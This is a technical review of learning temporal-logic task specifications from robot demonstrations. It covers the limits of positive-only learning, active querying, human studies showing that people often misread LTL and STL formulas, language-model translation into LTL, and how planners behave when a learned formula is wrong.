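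Formulas give some protection against bias, because the only information the 2017 score uses from the demonstrations is how many satisfy each candidate formula. A person's habit of moving slowly doesn't affect the result if it leaves those counts unchanged. This protection disappears if the candidate formulas include deadlines, because the learner can then mistake the person's usual pace for part of the task.

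## What a set of demonstrations leaves undecided

A learner can return the wrong formula even if every demonstration succeeds and the recordings contain no errors. Demonstrations show runs that the person accepts, but people rarely demonstrate runs they would reject, so the boundary between the two remains unclear.

### Two formulas that always fit

Any set of successful runs fits both the formula "true", which accepts every run, and the formula "the robot makes one of exactly these runs", which accepts only those runs. The intended formula usually lies somewhere between them, and the runs alone don't determine where. For this reason, *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), a short overview of two methods, observes that a learner with only positive examples has to favour more specific formulas, or it will end up with tautologies.

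Even an endless supply of permitted traces may not be enough to learn a rule. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives an infinite sequence of permitted traces, in which every permitted trace eventually appears. The learner guesses the rule after each trace, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. Gold proved that if a class of rules can describe every finite set of traces and at least one infinite set, no learner succeeds on every rule in the class. Automata and linear temporal logic on finite traces can both express such a class.

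The proof takes a learner that succeeds on every finite set and constructs a sequence of demonstrations that misleads it. All the lava-free runs, of any length, can be listed as t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. The learner sees t₁ repeatedly until it guesses "exactly t₁", which it must eventually do. It then sees t₂ until it guesses "exactly t₁ and t₂", and so on. Every lava-free run eventually appears, but the learner keeps changing its guess and so never settles on G ¬red.

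The theorem does not apply if the learner considers only finitely many formulas, for example those with at most ten nodes. In that case, the learner can always guess a formula that fits the runs so far, choosing one for which no stricter candidate also fits. Once the demonstrations have ruled out every candidate that forbids a permitted run, the remaining candidates all accept everything the true formula accepts, so the true formula is the strictest of them. A preference for strict formulas therefore leads to the right answer if the demonstrations eventually cover enough of the permitted behaviour. A person who demonstrates the most convenient route five times does not provide that coverage.

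### The strictest formula of limited size

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) turns this preference into a search. The user sets a maximum formula size, and the program looks for a formula within that limit that accepts all the examples and is *language-minimal*, meaning that no other such formula accepts a strictly smaller set of traces. The size limit excludes a formula that only lists the example runs, and minimality excludes "true" whenever a stricter formula fits.

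Their main method for temporal logic works as follows:

1. Start with "true" as the current formula.
2. Ask a solver for a formula within the size limit that accepts every example and rejects some trace that the current formula accepts.
3. If the new formula implies the current one, it is stricter, so it becomes the current formula.
4. Otherwise, find a trace that the new formula accepts and the current one rejects, and require all later proposals to reject it. This cannot exclude a formula stricter than the current one.
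5. Stop when the solver finds no further formula.

The formula the program returns depends heavily on the size limit. Suppose a robot makes two runs of three steps. It is on a charger only at the last step of one run, and only at the last two steps of the other. With a limit of two nodes, both ¬yellow ("the robot starts off the charger") and F yellow ("the robot reaches a charger") are language-minimal, because neither implies the other, so the program may return either. With a larger limit, it can join these two formulas, and with a large enough one, it can list the two runs.

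Roy and colleagues tested the method on 12 common formula patterns, with 10,000 positive traces for each. In seven cases, the learned formula accepted some trace that the true formula forbids, so a robot that planned with it could break the true rule. In the other five, it was at least as strict as the true formula. The experiments limited formulas to ten nodes and running time to 1,000 seconds. The program also compared formulas only on traces of up to eight steps, because the length needed for a guarantee grows doubly exponentially with the size limit. Any of these restrictions may have contributed to the seven failures.

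They also applied the method to traces from a simulated drone. One learned formula means that the drone either glides throughout or never glides, and another that every change in yaw comes with a change in roll. The second could just describe how the aircraft turns. The method treats the system as a black box. This suits the paper's aim of describing behaviour, but inferring an intention requires separating what the pilot wanted from what the aircraft does anyway. The 2017 score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues can separate the two if the dynamics are known, because it gives almost no credit to a rule that random actions nearly always satisfy.

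### Odds of 100,000 to 1 for an accidental condition

That score also favours strict formulas. Suppose five demonstrations satisfy both the intended formula, which has a chance rate of 0.1, and a stricter one with a chance rate of 0.01. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the odds in favour of the stricter formula are

(0.1 / 0.01)⁵ = 100,000 to 1.

The extra condition may be an accident. For example, it could require the robot to cross a doormat that the person crossed five times only because it lay on a convenient route.

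The odds are correct if the model of the demonstrator is correct. In that model, someone who intends only the looser formula otherwise moves at random and crosses the mat in one run out of ten, so they would cross it in all five runs only once in 100,000 attempts. But people don't choose each route independently. If the person picked a route once and repeated it, the five runs reflect a single choice, and the fair odds are about 10 to 1.

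A large candidate class makes coincidental matches likely even when the runs are independent. Suppose the class contains the intended formula and a million stricter ones, each adding an unrelated condition that a tenth of the suitable runs meet. About ten of the million conditions will then hold in all five demonstrations by chance. If all the formulas were equally plausible beforehand, each of those ten formulas is now 100,000 times as probable as the intended one, whose probability falls to about one in a million. A prior that gives half the probability to the intended formula and spreads the rest evenly over the others would make the intended formula about as probable as those ten combined.

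Varied demonstrations rule out many more accidental conditions than repeated ones. After ten runs with independently chosen routes, the expected number of accidental conditions that still fit is 0.0001. After ten runs along the same route, every condition that the route satisfies still fits.

### When no demonstration goes near water

If the charging robot never touches water in the demonstrations, every run satisfies both the drying rule and a ban on water by default. The table compares three candidates, and the second is the full task.

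| Candidate | Dry run to a charger | Through water, then drying, then charging | Through water, then straight to a charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| charge and avoid lava | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| the same, with the drying rule | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| the same, with a ban on water | accepts | rejects | rejects |

When the robot stays dry in every run, Jha and Rushby report the formula "charge and avoid lava". That formula cannot score highest under their own measure if the full task is also a candidate, because the full task fits the same runs and is stricter. A ban on water is stricter still and would score higher than both. A learner biased toward short formulas drops the drying rule, so the robot may charge while wet. A learner biased toward strict formulas replaces the rule with the ban, so the robot will not cross water even if there is no other way to reach a charger.

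The table also shows which formulas further demonstrations can rule out. One successful run through water and then over a drying tile refutes the ban. No successful run can refute "charge and avoid lava", because that formula accepts everything the full task accepts. To reject it outright, the learner needs a run that somebody has labelled a failure. Without one, the learner has only the weaker evidence that the person took a detour the formula doesn't explain.

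Jha and Rushby propose that the learner and the demonstrator resolve such ambiguities by showing each other behaviour. The learner first compares the best formula with each alternative by the difference in their average scores per demonstration. For example, if "charge and avoid lava" had a chance rate of 0.1 and the full task one of 0.08, the difference would be ln(0.1/0.08) = 0.22, and five dry runs would favour the full task by only 3 to 1. When an alternative scores this close to the best formula, the learner plans and performs a run that satisfies the alternative. The demonstrator applies the same inference method to that run to work out what the learner has understood, then responds with further demonstrations. They continue until every alternative scores far below the best formula.

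In the example, the rival formula requires the robot to charge, avoid lava and visit water. This is an odd choice, because none of the dry runs visits water, so the rival would score zero. The run the learner plans is still informative. It goes through water and straight to a charger, so a demonstrator who sees it knows the learner lacks the drying rule.

The exchange works only if each side can predict what the other will infer. Jha and Rushby assume that both use the same inference method, and they leave differences in background knowledge and errors in simulating the other side for later work. Suppose instead that the demonstrator expects the learner to prefer short formulas, but the learner prefers strict ones. To teach "charge and avoid lava", the demonstrator gives a few demonstrations that never touch water, predicts that the learner has understood, and stops. The learner has inferred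 a ban on water. Jha and Rushby describe their procedure as a scenario and report no measurements of how often it succeeds.

### Formulas that agree in one environment and differ in another

A learner cannot distinguish some formulas even if it sees every run possible in its environment. In the Taxi task, a standard simulation, a taxi has to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. Let p mean that the passenger is in the taxi and g that the passenger has been delivered. "Deliver" is F g, and "pick up, then deliver" is F(p ∧ F g). The passenger can reach the destination only by riding in the taxi, so both formulas have the same value for every possible run.

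Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if they agree on all of its feasible traces. Such formulas also have equal chance rates, so they get exactly the same 2017 score. A learner that keeps a distribution over formulas would keep both, weighted by their prior probabilities. The difference matters once the environment changes. For example, if a second taxi can bring the passenger to the destination, the first taxi satisfies "deliver" without moving, but it must still collect the passenger to satisfy the longer formula.

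The same thing can happen with the charging robot. If every path from water to a charger crosses a drying tile, "charge and avoid lava" is equivalent to the full task, but the two differ on a map with a direct path from water to a charger.

Reward machines have a similar limit. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study it with much better data than demonstrations provide. Their learner sees neither the rewards nor the machine's state. For each environment state and each possible history of propositions up to some length, however, it knows the exact probability of every action that an optimal agent takes. (The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so that its behaviour covers everything reachable.)

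If two histories end in the same environment state but the agent acts differently after them, the machine must be in a different state after each. The program collects all such pairs of histories and uses a solver to find the smallest machine that ends in different states for the two histories in each pair. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then supplies the rewards. Shehab and colleagues prove that the result is *policy-equivalent* to the true machine, meaning that it leads to the same behaviour in that environment after every possible history. The proof requires histories of length up to |S| · u², where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. In their examples, much shorter histories were enough.

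| Task | Environment states | Machine states allowed | History length used | Length in the proof | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 6 | 256 | one, apart from renaming its states |
| patrol with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 4 | 9 | 144 | one, apart from renaming |
| stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 3 | 9 | 540 | one, apart from renaming |
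| stack blocks in two arrangements and avoid a third | 60 | 4 | 8 | 960 | more than 1,000 |

In the last task, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it succeeds. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases, no later action affects the reward, so the agent acts at random. So many machines fit because the agent behaves the same way after success as after permanent failure. If the machine is limited to three states, only one fits, apart from versions that just rename the states, and it apparently uses the same state for success and failure. This machine reproduces the agent's behaviour, but an engineer who wanted to add "after succeeding, put the blocks away" would have no state that means success.

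These results assume exact knowledge of the agent's behaviour, and Shehab and colleagues leave finite sets of demonstrations for future work. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) search for the most probable reward machine given an expert's behaviour. They report that agents perform well when they optimise the inferred reward. In a single environment, however, all policy-equivalent machines lead to equally good performance, so performing well there doesn't show which machine is right.

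### Telling the robot what the demonstration left out

Another way to fill the gap is to state the missing requirement. Innes and Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that some rules are easy to say but would take an enormous number of demonstrations to convey, such as a speed limit that applies only near fragile objects. Their expert demonstrates a movement and then adds formulas in temporal logic. A neural network learns a trajectory that minimises

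imitation loss + η · constraint loss.

The imitation loss is the average squared distance from the demonstration, the constraint loss measures how badly the trajectory violates the formula, and η sets the balance between them.

One task for a PR-2 robot was to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The people controlling the robot remotely tended to tip the cup too early, so they added the rule "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". The constraint loss fell from 0.083 to 0.004, while the imitation loss rose from 0.003 to 0.029. The robot delayed the full tip, but it also brought the cup near the container sooner, so the rule applied for less of the movement. In a reaching task, the expert added two goals that were not in the demonstration, avoiding a bowl and visiting a green cube. The constraint loss fell from 0.114 to 0.010.

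If the constraint loss were exactly zero, the trajectory would satisfy the rule, up to a small smoothing error. But training only balances that loss against imitation, so the loss may not reach zero. In a simpler two-dimensional test, adding a speed limit reduced the constraint loss only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. The method also doesn't help the learner with requirements that the expert doesn't think to mention, such as the box rule that Cuellar and colleagues' participants followed but rarely wrote down.

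### Asking about runs on which the candidates disagree

In the method of Roy and Huang, the learner decides what to ask, and the person only has to say whether particular runs are acceptable. The learner starts with ten labelled traces and generates every formula up to a given size that agrees with them. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the current best guess and a rival formula.
2. Search for a trace that one of them accepts and the other rejects.
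3. If there is none, the two are equivalent, so discard the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the trace, and discard every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the guess is among them, the rival replaces it.

In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one stage, the learner guesses that every pickup must eventually be followed by a delivery. The learner then asks about the trace pickup, pickup, deliver, which the guess allows and the intended rule forbids. The teacher rejects the trace, which rules out the guess. No successful demonstration could have ruled it out, because the guess allows every run that the intended rule allows.

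Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, with five runs for each. For 20 of the targets, the learner could ask about any sequence of events. The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments (an office, the Taxi task and two layouts of a key-and-door puzzle), where it could ask only about feasible traces. Roy and Huang compared two stopping rules. Under the exhaustive rule, the learner continued until no remaining rival differed from its guess. Under the quicker rule, it stopped once it had nothing to ask about its three top-ranked rivals.

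| Rivals compared first | Correct runs, top three only: any traces | Correct runs, top three only: environments | Average labels, exhaustive: any traces | Average labels, exhaustive: environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest | 92 of 100 | 40 of 80 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| most similar to the guess | 64 of 100 | 40 of 80 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| least similar to the guess | 100 of 100 | 41 of 80 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
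| those that split the candidates most evenly | 100 of 100 | 64 of 80 | 15.7 | 12.4 |

Under the exhaustive rule, all 180 runs in each row ended with a formula equivalent to the target, at least relative to its environment. The averages include the initial traces. So few labels are enough because one answer can remove a large share of the candidates. For targets with seven nodes, the program generated about four million formulas and needed 20.9 labels on average. Reducing four million formulas to one by halving takes 22 steps.

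The quicker rule often failed because the top three rivals were other ways of writing the guess. The exhaustive learner discarded about 300 such duplicates per run in environments, compared with 12 to 20 when any trace was possible. In 30 of the 80 environment runs, the learner returned the target formula, apart from differences in notation. In the other 50, it returned a formula that agreed with the target on all feasible traces but might differ on other traces.

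### Why random tests miss wrong formulas

Testing whether the teacher agrees with a learned formula on random runs can miss most wrong formulas. Roy and Huang tested the formulas that the quicker rule had produced. When any trace was possible, 44 of them were wrong, and 60 random tests per formula exposed every one. In the environments, 135 were wrong, and 60 tests exposed only 3. Using 300 tests exposed 21, including all 15 wrong formulas in the key-and-door puzzles but only 6 of 105 in the office and none of 15 in the Taxi task.

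Random actions rarely lead to situations where the formulas disagree. A taxi that moves at random, for example, seldom completes a delivery. The wrong formulas that passed the tests disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs. At that rate, 60 tests have an 11% chance of including a disagreement, and 300 tests have a 45% chance.

The statistical guarantee is correct but weak. If a formula passes 60 random tests, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong on no more than 5% of such runs. This gives little assurance when a planner uses the formula, because a planner searches for runs that satisfy it instead of acting at random. Random actions may almost never produce those runs.

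### Hints and the perfect teacher

The learner can also ask for hints in ordinary language, for example whether something required is missing. Roy and Huang used simulated hints in their experiments and did not test the translation from language into logic. When the learner used a correct hint to search a smaller set of formulas first, it needed up to 16% fewer labels. When the hint was wrong, this approach cut the success rate of the exhaustive rule to between 54% and 74%, because the learner could find a formula in the smaller set that fitted all the labels and stop there. Some of these failures were trivial, such as one where the learned formula differed from the target only on the empty trace. Using hints only to decide which rivals to compare first was safer, since every exhaustive run still succeeded when the hints were wrong.

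The teacher was a program that evaluated the target formula, so it never made a mistake. A single wrong label would make the learner permanently discard the true formula. If a person had an independent 2% chance of mislabelling each trace, about 28% of runs with 16 labels would contain at least one error. Roy and Huang list noisy labels and a study with human users as future work.

They also set the maximum formula size to one node more than the target, which requires knowing the target's size to within one node. If the limit is too low, the true formula is not among the candidates, and the learner can finish with a wrong formula that fits every label. Raising the limit as a precaution quickly increases the time and memory needed. For one target with seven nodes, raising the limit from eight to nine meant generating 31.4 million formulas, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

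## Whether people and automatic checks catch a wrong formula

Roy and Huang's teacher labels runs and never has to read a formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz rely on an instructor to read the formula and object if it is wrong. This safeguard works only if readers notice wrong formulas, and few researchers have tested whether they do. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim formal specifications are interpretable. None reported an experiment in which anyone other than the authors interpreted the formulas.

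### Misreadings of "until" and "eventually"

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. Ninety students first wrote and answered questions about formulas, and the questions that caused the most trouble became a test. Two later classes and a group of researchers who already knew some LTL took versions of it. The test had three tasks: explain a formula in English, write a formula for an English sentence, and judge whether a short trace satisfies a formula.

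| Group | Errors explaining a formula | Errors writing a formula | Trace judgements that showed a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% | 12% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% | 3% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% | 14% |

The researchers read formulas more accurately than they wrote them, as the object-placement study would suggest, but they still misread about one in seven. These rates probably overstate how often people err on ordinary formulas, because the test questions were chosen for their difficulty. On the other hand, the formulas were very short.

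Many of the mistakes concerned "until". About half of the 57 students thought that a U b allows b never to happen. They would think that a robot satisfies ¬yellow U brown if it stays off chargers forever and never reaches a drying tile, although the formula requires it to reach one. When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". Without it, an "if ... then" rule applies only to the first instant, so a run satisfies the rule whenever the condition is false at the start.

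Another mistake is easier to see in a trace. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Several people wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red),

which means that at some point the light is on and afterwards stays off. A correct formula is

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red),

which also requires the light to be off before that point. The table evaluates both on a trace in which the light comes on twice. The last state repeats forever.

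| Instant | Light | red ∧ X G ¬red | Off at every earlier instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | no | yes |
| 2 | off | no | no |
| 3 | on | yes | no |
| 4 | off | no | no |

The wrong formula is true here because instant 3 has a "yes" in the third column, but the correct formula is false because no instant has a "yes" in both of the last two columns. Four answers from researchers and fifteen from students contained this kind of error, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

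### Predicting what a formula allows

An instructor who understands a formula must still work out whether it allows any unacceptable behaviour. Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Each participant judged 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case had a starting map and a formula in signal temporal logic that constrained the blue team's moves. Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

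Participants got 45% of the cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In half of the available cases every plan wins, so someone who always answered "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about good formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss, which are the ones an instructor most needs to catch.

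Participants saw some formulas in symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, and neither did the length or nesting of the formulas. Participants who were familiar with formal methods were more accurate, though the correlation was weak (0.28). Their confidence was no more reliable, because they were equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

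Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan that fits the formula. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people explore further. Their 55 participants each judged ten formulas in a similar game, but with only two possible answers, "always wins" and "can lose". Some had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the formula before answering "always wins", or one losing run that satisfied it before answering "can lose". For one group, a program rejected any run that violated the formula.

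| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| only judged | 62% | 20 minutes |
| drew runs without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| drew runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures exclude eight people who gave up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud session. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but each group had only 13 to 15 people. The five-point gap between the first and last groups has a margin of error of about 12 points, so drawing runs might still help a little. Participants' confidence again did not track their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect this time, although only seven participants rated their familiarity highly.

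The runs that people drew help to explain their mistakes. Without feedback, 34% of the runs violated the formula. But when a formula allowed a loss, people who missed this were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They could follow the formula, but they had drawn three winning runs, which don't show that every run wins. One participant had a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the formula would stop it.

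Hurley and colleagues made the formulas harder to read than necessary. They wrote every rule in grid coordinates, because a rule about the distance to the goal and to the opponents would have made the task trivial. The rest of the game was simple, though, since the maps were small and the opponents never moved. A learned formula over well-chosen propositions, such as H ¬red ∧ O yellow, is closer to the kind of rule they avoided. The studies therefore give good reason to doubt that formulas are readable in general, but they don't show that people would miss errors in a short formula about lava and chargers.

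### Example traces and plain-language restatements

STL Debugger shows users example traces, which are signals that satisfy a formula they have written, so that they can notice where the formula differs from what they meant and revise it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that the tool was useful even to logicians, who used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations. However, a report from the tool's users is weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

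An example can reveal a mistake only if the formula and the intention disagree about it. Random runs often miss such cases, as Roy and Huang's tests showed. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing runs that barely satisfy the formula, which a program can find in signal temporal logic by searching for low robustness. For "always at least 1 metre from the person", such a run would pass the person at 1.01 metres, and someone who had meant 2 metres would probably object. But if the formula left out the person, this search would not favour runs that come close to anyone. A program can also search for a run that satisfies one formula and violates another, like the blinking light above, but it needs both formulas.

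Restating a formula in English removes the unfamiliar symbols, but a literal restatement can preserve the misunderstanding. For example, "The robot stays off chargers until it reaches a drying tile" sounds as if the robot might never have to reach one. "The robot must reach a drying tile, and until then it stays off chargers" is clearer, but its writer has to know which part people misread. Even with a clear restatement, readers still have to work out what the rule permits on a particular map, which may be why the English text did not help Siu and colleagues' participants.

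### Vacuity and consistency checks

Some checks need no reader. A *vacuity check* looks for formulas that hold only because their condition never arises. Suppose the charging robot stays dry in all five demonstrations. Every run then satisfies the drying rule

H((yellow ∧ O blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

To test for vacuity, a program replaces the part after the arrow with "false" and evaluates the formula again. The new formula is true only if the robot never charges after having been in water. All five runs satisfy it, so the part about drying made no difference. The warning means that the demonstrations never tested the drying rule. The engineer can't tell from it whether the rule is right, because a rule that banned wet robots from ever charging would trigger the same warning. An engineer can also run the check on a plan, to catch an agent that satisfies the rule by never getting wet.

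*Consistency checks* test whether any trace satisfies or violates a formula, and whether several requirements can hold together. They would expose a conflict between "visit water" and "never touch water". They can also reveal experts' mistakes. Greenman and colleagues describe one common wrong answer, (G red) U ¬red, as unsatisfiable, but any run that starts with the light off satisfies it, because "until" places no condition on its left side if the right side already holds. A solver would reveal the mistake by returning such a run.

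Passing these checks is weak evidence that a formula is right. The wrong formula for the red light passes all of them. Some traces satisfy it, others violate it, and on the trace in the table, replacing any part of it with "false" changes the result. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system for translating English into LTL. Of the system's outputs, 86.2% were grammatical, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed those checks were wrong by that standard.

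Automatic checks compare a formula with something already written down, such as a trace, a model of the robot or another formula, so they cannot compare it with an intention that nobody has stated. Greenman and colleagues point out that testing a formula against a system may not help either, because no counterexample appears if both are wrong in the same way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that if the formula is wrong, a model checker (a program that tests whether a system or plan satisfies a formula) may find no violation in an unsafe plan and so give false assurance.

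### Translation by language models

A person could state the intention in English and have a language model translate it into LTL. A program could then test whether the translation is equivalent to the learned formula and, if it isn't, produce a trace that satisfies one but not the other. The usefulness of this check depends on the quality of the translation.

Danso, Hasan and colleagues (*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on 306 sentences derived from Greenman and colleagues' material and 141 from textbooks. They told the models which proposition stood for which phrase, and used a model checker to test whether each translation and its reference formula implied each other. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24% of the translations were equivalent to the reference, and only about half were grammatical. The models did much better when they wrote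 formulas as Python data structures, and the strongest got over 61% right. In many of the remaining errors, a temporal operator covered too much or too little of the formula.

The newest of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025, so the figures say little about the best models of late 2026. Other evaluations give a mixed picture:

- According to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems correctly without examples. In one error, its formula required an output to be set at the very moment the system entered a mode, although the requirement implied a different timing.
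- *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) is more favourable and calls the accuracy of current models practically significant when the prompt includes a few examples. Some of the remaining errors were subtle. One formula looked like a standard "if this happens, then respond" rule but was true in the wrong situations.
- *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) used 1,475 formulas to study what makes translation difficult. Models failed more often when the formula was larger, more deeply nested or needed a larger automaton. The length of the English text was a less consistent predictor.

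The last result is a problem for advocates of formulas, because formulas have the clearest advantage over simple rewards in tasks that require memory. The survey found no study of open-ended tasks with fewer than 10% errors in meaning. It also reports that over 90% of translations are grammatical, far more than Danso and colleagues found, so prompts and restrictions on the output evidently matter a great deal.

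Faulty benchmarks may distort these scores. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) describes benchmarks that translate "Go to the green room and then go to the blue room" into F green ⇒ F blue, without defining either proposition. If the arrow means "if ... then", a robot that never moves satisfies this formula. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a test sentence so garbled that even the reference formula did not make its meaning clear. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2026) argues that existing tests of translation into first-order logic, which describes objects and their relations, can misrepresent what models can do. It finds strong performance from conversational models under a new protocol. This result may not carry over to LTL, where many of the errors involve time.

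If a translation is right 61% of the time, it will disagree with a correct learned formula in the other 39% of cases. The disagreement doesn't show which formula is wrong, but the person can judge a specific run on which the two differ. Agreement is more reassuring, because a learner and a translator are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident. Both can still omit a requirement that the person neither demonstrated nor mentioned.

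Danso and colleagues did not test translation from LTL into English, which a tool that explains formulas would need. In their closest test, models judged whether traces satisfy formulas. With the Python format, the models accepted 78% of satisfying traces and rejected 81% of violating ones, so they were better at spotting violations. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found the opposite bias in people, who had more trouble recognising a trace that violates a formula than one that satisfies it. An ordinary program can do this task exactly, so there is no need to rely on models or people for it.

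### Is a reward model harder to inspect?

Proponents of formulas can reply that a numerical reward is even harder to check. A learned reward may be a neural network with millions of parameters, none of which means anything to a reader. None of the three human studies included a reward model, so an accuracy of 45% or 65% could still be better than people would achieve with one.

A reward with one number each for lava, chargers and being wet is easy to read, but as the earlier lava example showed, a reader can't tell from those numbers alone whether the robot will cross lava. With a formula, a program can search a model of the world for a run that satisfies the formula and touches lava. If there is none, the formula rules out that accident in the model. A program could also have answered every question in the capture-the-flag studies, because the researchers had defined winning exactly, but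 they used winning as a stand-in for intentions that people can't define so neatly. This suggests leaving software to check for the failures that people can name and people to look for the rest, though the studies cast doubt on how well people would find those by reading.

Proponents can also ask people to judge examples instead of reading formulas. Roy and Huang take this approach, but with a simulated teacher. Greenman and colleagues' participants made fewer identifiable errors with traces than with explanations. This supports the idea only indirectly, because they were comparing each trace with a formula, not with something they wanted. Engineers can also use examples to check reward models, by showing people the runs that a learned reward ranks highest. Formulas keep one advantage, because it is usually much harder to prove that two candidates never disagree when they are neural networks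 that score runs.

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare formulas and rewards in the same experiment. Participants would first demonstrate a task with a known purpose. From their demonstrations, the researchers would learn both a formula and a reward, and would include some that lead to wrong behaviour, with errors of similar severity in both. They would then assign participants at random to inspect one of the following for the same length of time:

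- the formula, with a plain-language restatement;
- the formula, with runs that barely satisfy it or separate it from its closest rivals;
- the reward, with whatever explanation suits it best;
- only the behaviour that the formula or the reward produces.

The main results would be the share of wrong objectives that people catch and the share of correct ones that they reject. Researchers should report the two separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether people tend to approve everything. They should also let participants make corrections and test the corrected robots on new maps, since people may notice an error but fail to fix it. If scores vary as much as they did in Hurley and colleagues' study, each condition would need about 35 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, and about 140 to detect a difference of five.

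## What an agent does when its formula is wrong

If readers and automatic checks miss an error in a formula, it reaches the planner. The planner looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula it receives, according to its own model of the world, so any guarantee it gives applies only to that formula in that model. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, Quartey (2026) writes that a plan constructed by software to satisfy a formula is correct "relative to its specification, grounding, and action model". The grounding links each proposition to something in the world, such as the word "whiteboard" to a particular whiteboard, and the action model describes what the robot's actions do.

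How much of a guarantee carries over to the person's intention follows from basic probability:

The probability that an agent's run is what the person wanted has this lower bound: P(the run is what the person wanted) ≥ P(the run satisfies the formula) − P(the run satisfies the formula but is not what the person wanted).

The planner maximises the first term on the right. It cannot compute the second, which depends on the intention, and nothing in its search keeps that term small.

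In Quartey's system, a language model translates an instruction into temporal logic, vision models find the objects it mentions, and a planner searches for a route that satisfies the formula. He tested it on 150 instructions in five real environments, with a 2023 version of GPT-4 and no human correction. His percentages work out to 130 instructions for which the plan had the intended order of subgoals, and 118 for which it met every requirement. For the other 32, the planner either found no plan or found one that did not do what the instruction asked. Formulas still helped on the 76 instructions with complicated ordering or things to avoid. The system succeeded on 55 of these, while two systems in which a language model chose skills or wrote code directly succeeded on 28 and 29.

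### Four errors and the behaviour they produce

The table gives one invented example of each error. The last column gives the highest probability any policy could have of doing what the person wanted.

| Error | Probability the planner reports | Probability of doing what the person wanted | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing clause | 1.00 | 0 | 0.91 |
| accidental clause | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
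| reversed implication | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| misread proposition | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Suppose the learned formula is missing a clause, so the charging robot has rules to charge and avoid lava but no drying rule. A dry route runs beside lava for three steps, and at each step the wind has a 1/32 chance of pushing the robot in, so the robot stays out of the lava with probability (31/32)³ = 0.91. Another route goes through water, far from any lava or drying tile. The planner chooses the water route because it calculates a 1.00 probability of satisfying the formula, and the robot charges wet every time. With the drying rule, the planner would have chosen the dry route and calculated 0.91. Removing a clause can never lower the best probability a planner can find, so a high probability is not evidence that the formula is complete.

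On a map without wind, the same robot might happen to take a dry route and look as if it knew the rule. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proves the general result that a policy certain to satisfy a strict formula is also optimal for every looser formula that the strict one implies. Which optimal policy the agent follows then depends on how the planner or the training breaks ties. Good behaviour on one map therefore doesn't show that the formula contained the clause.

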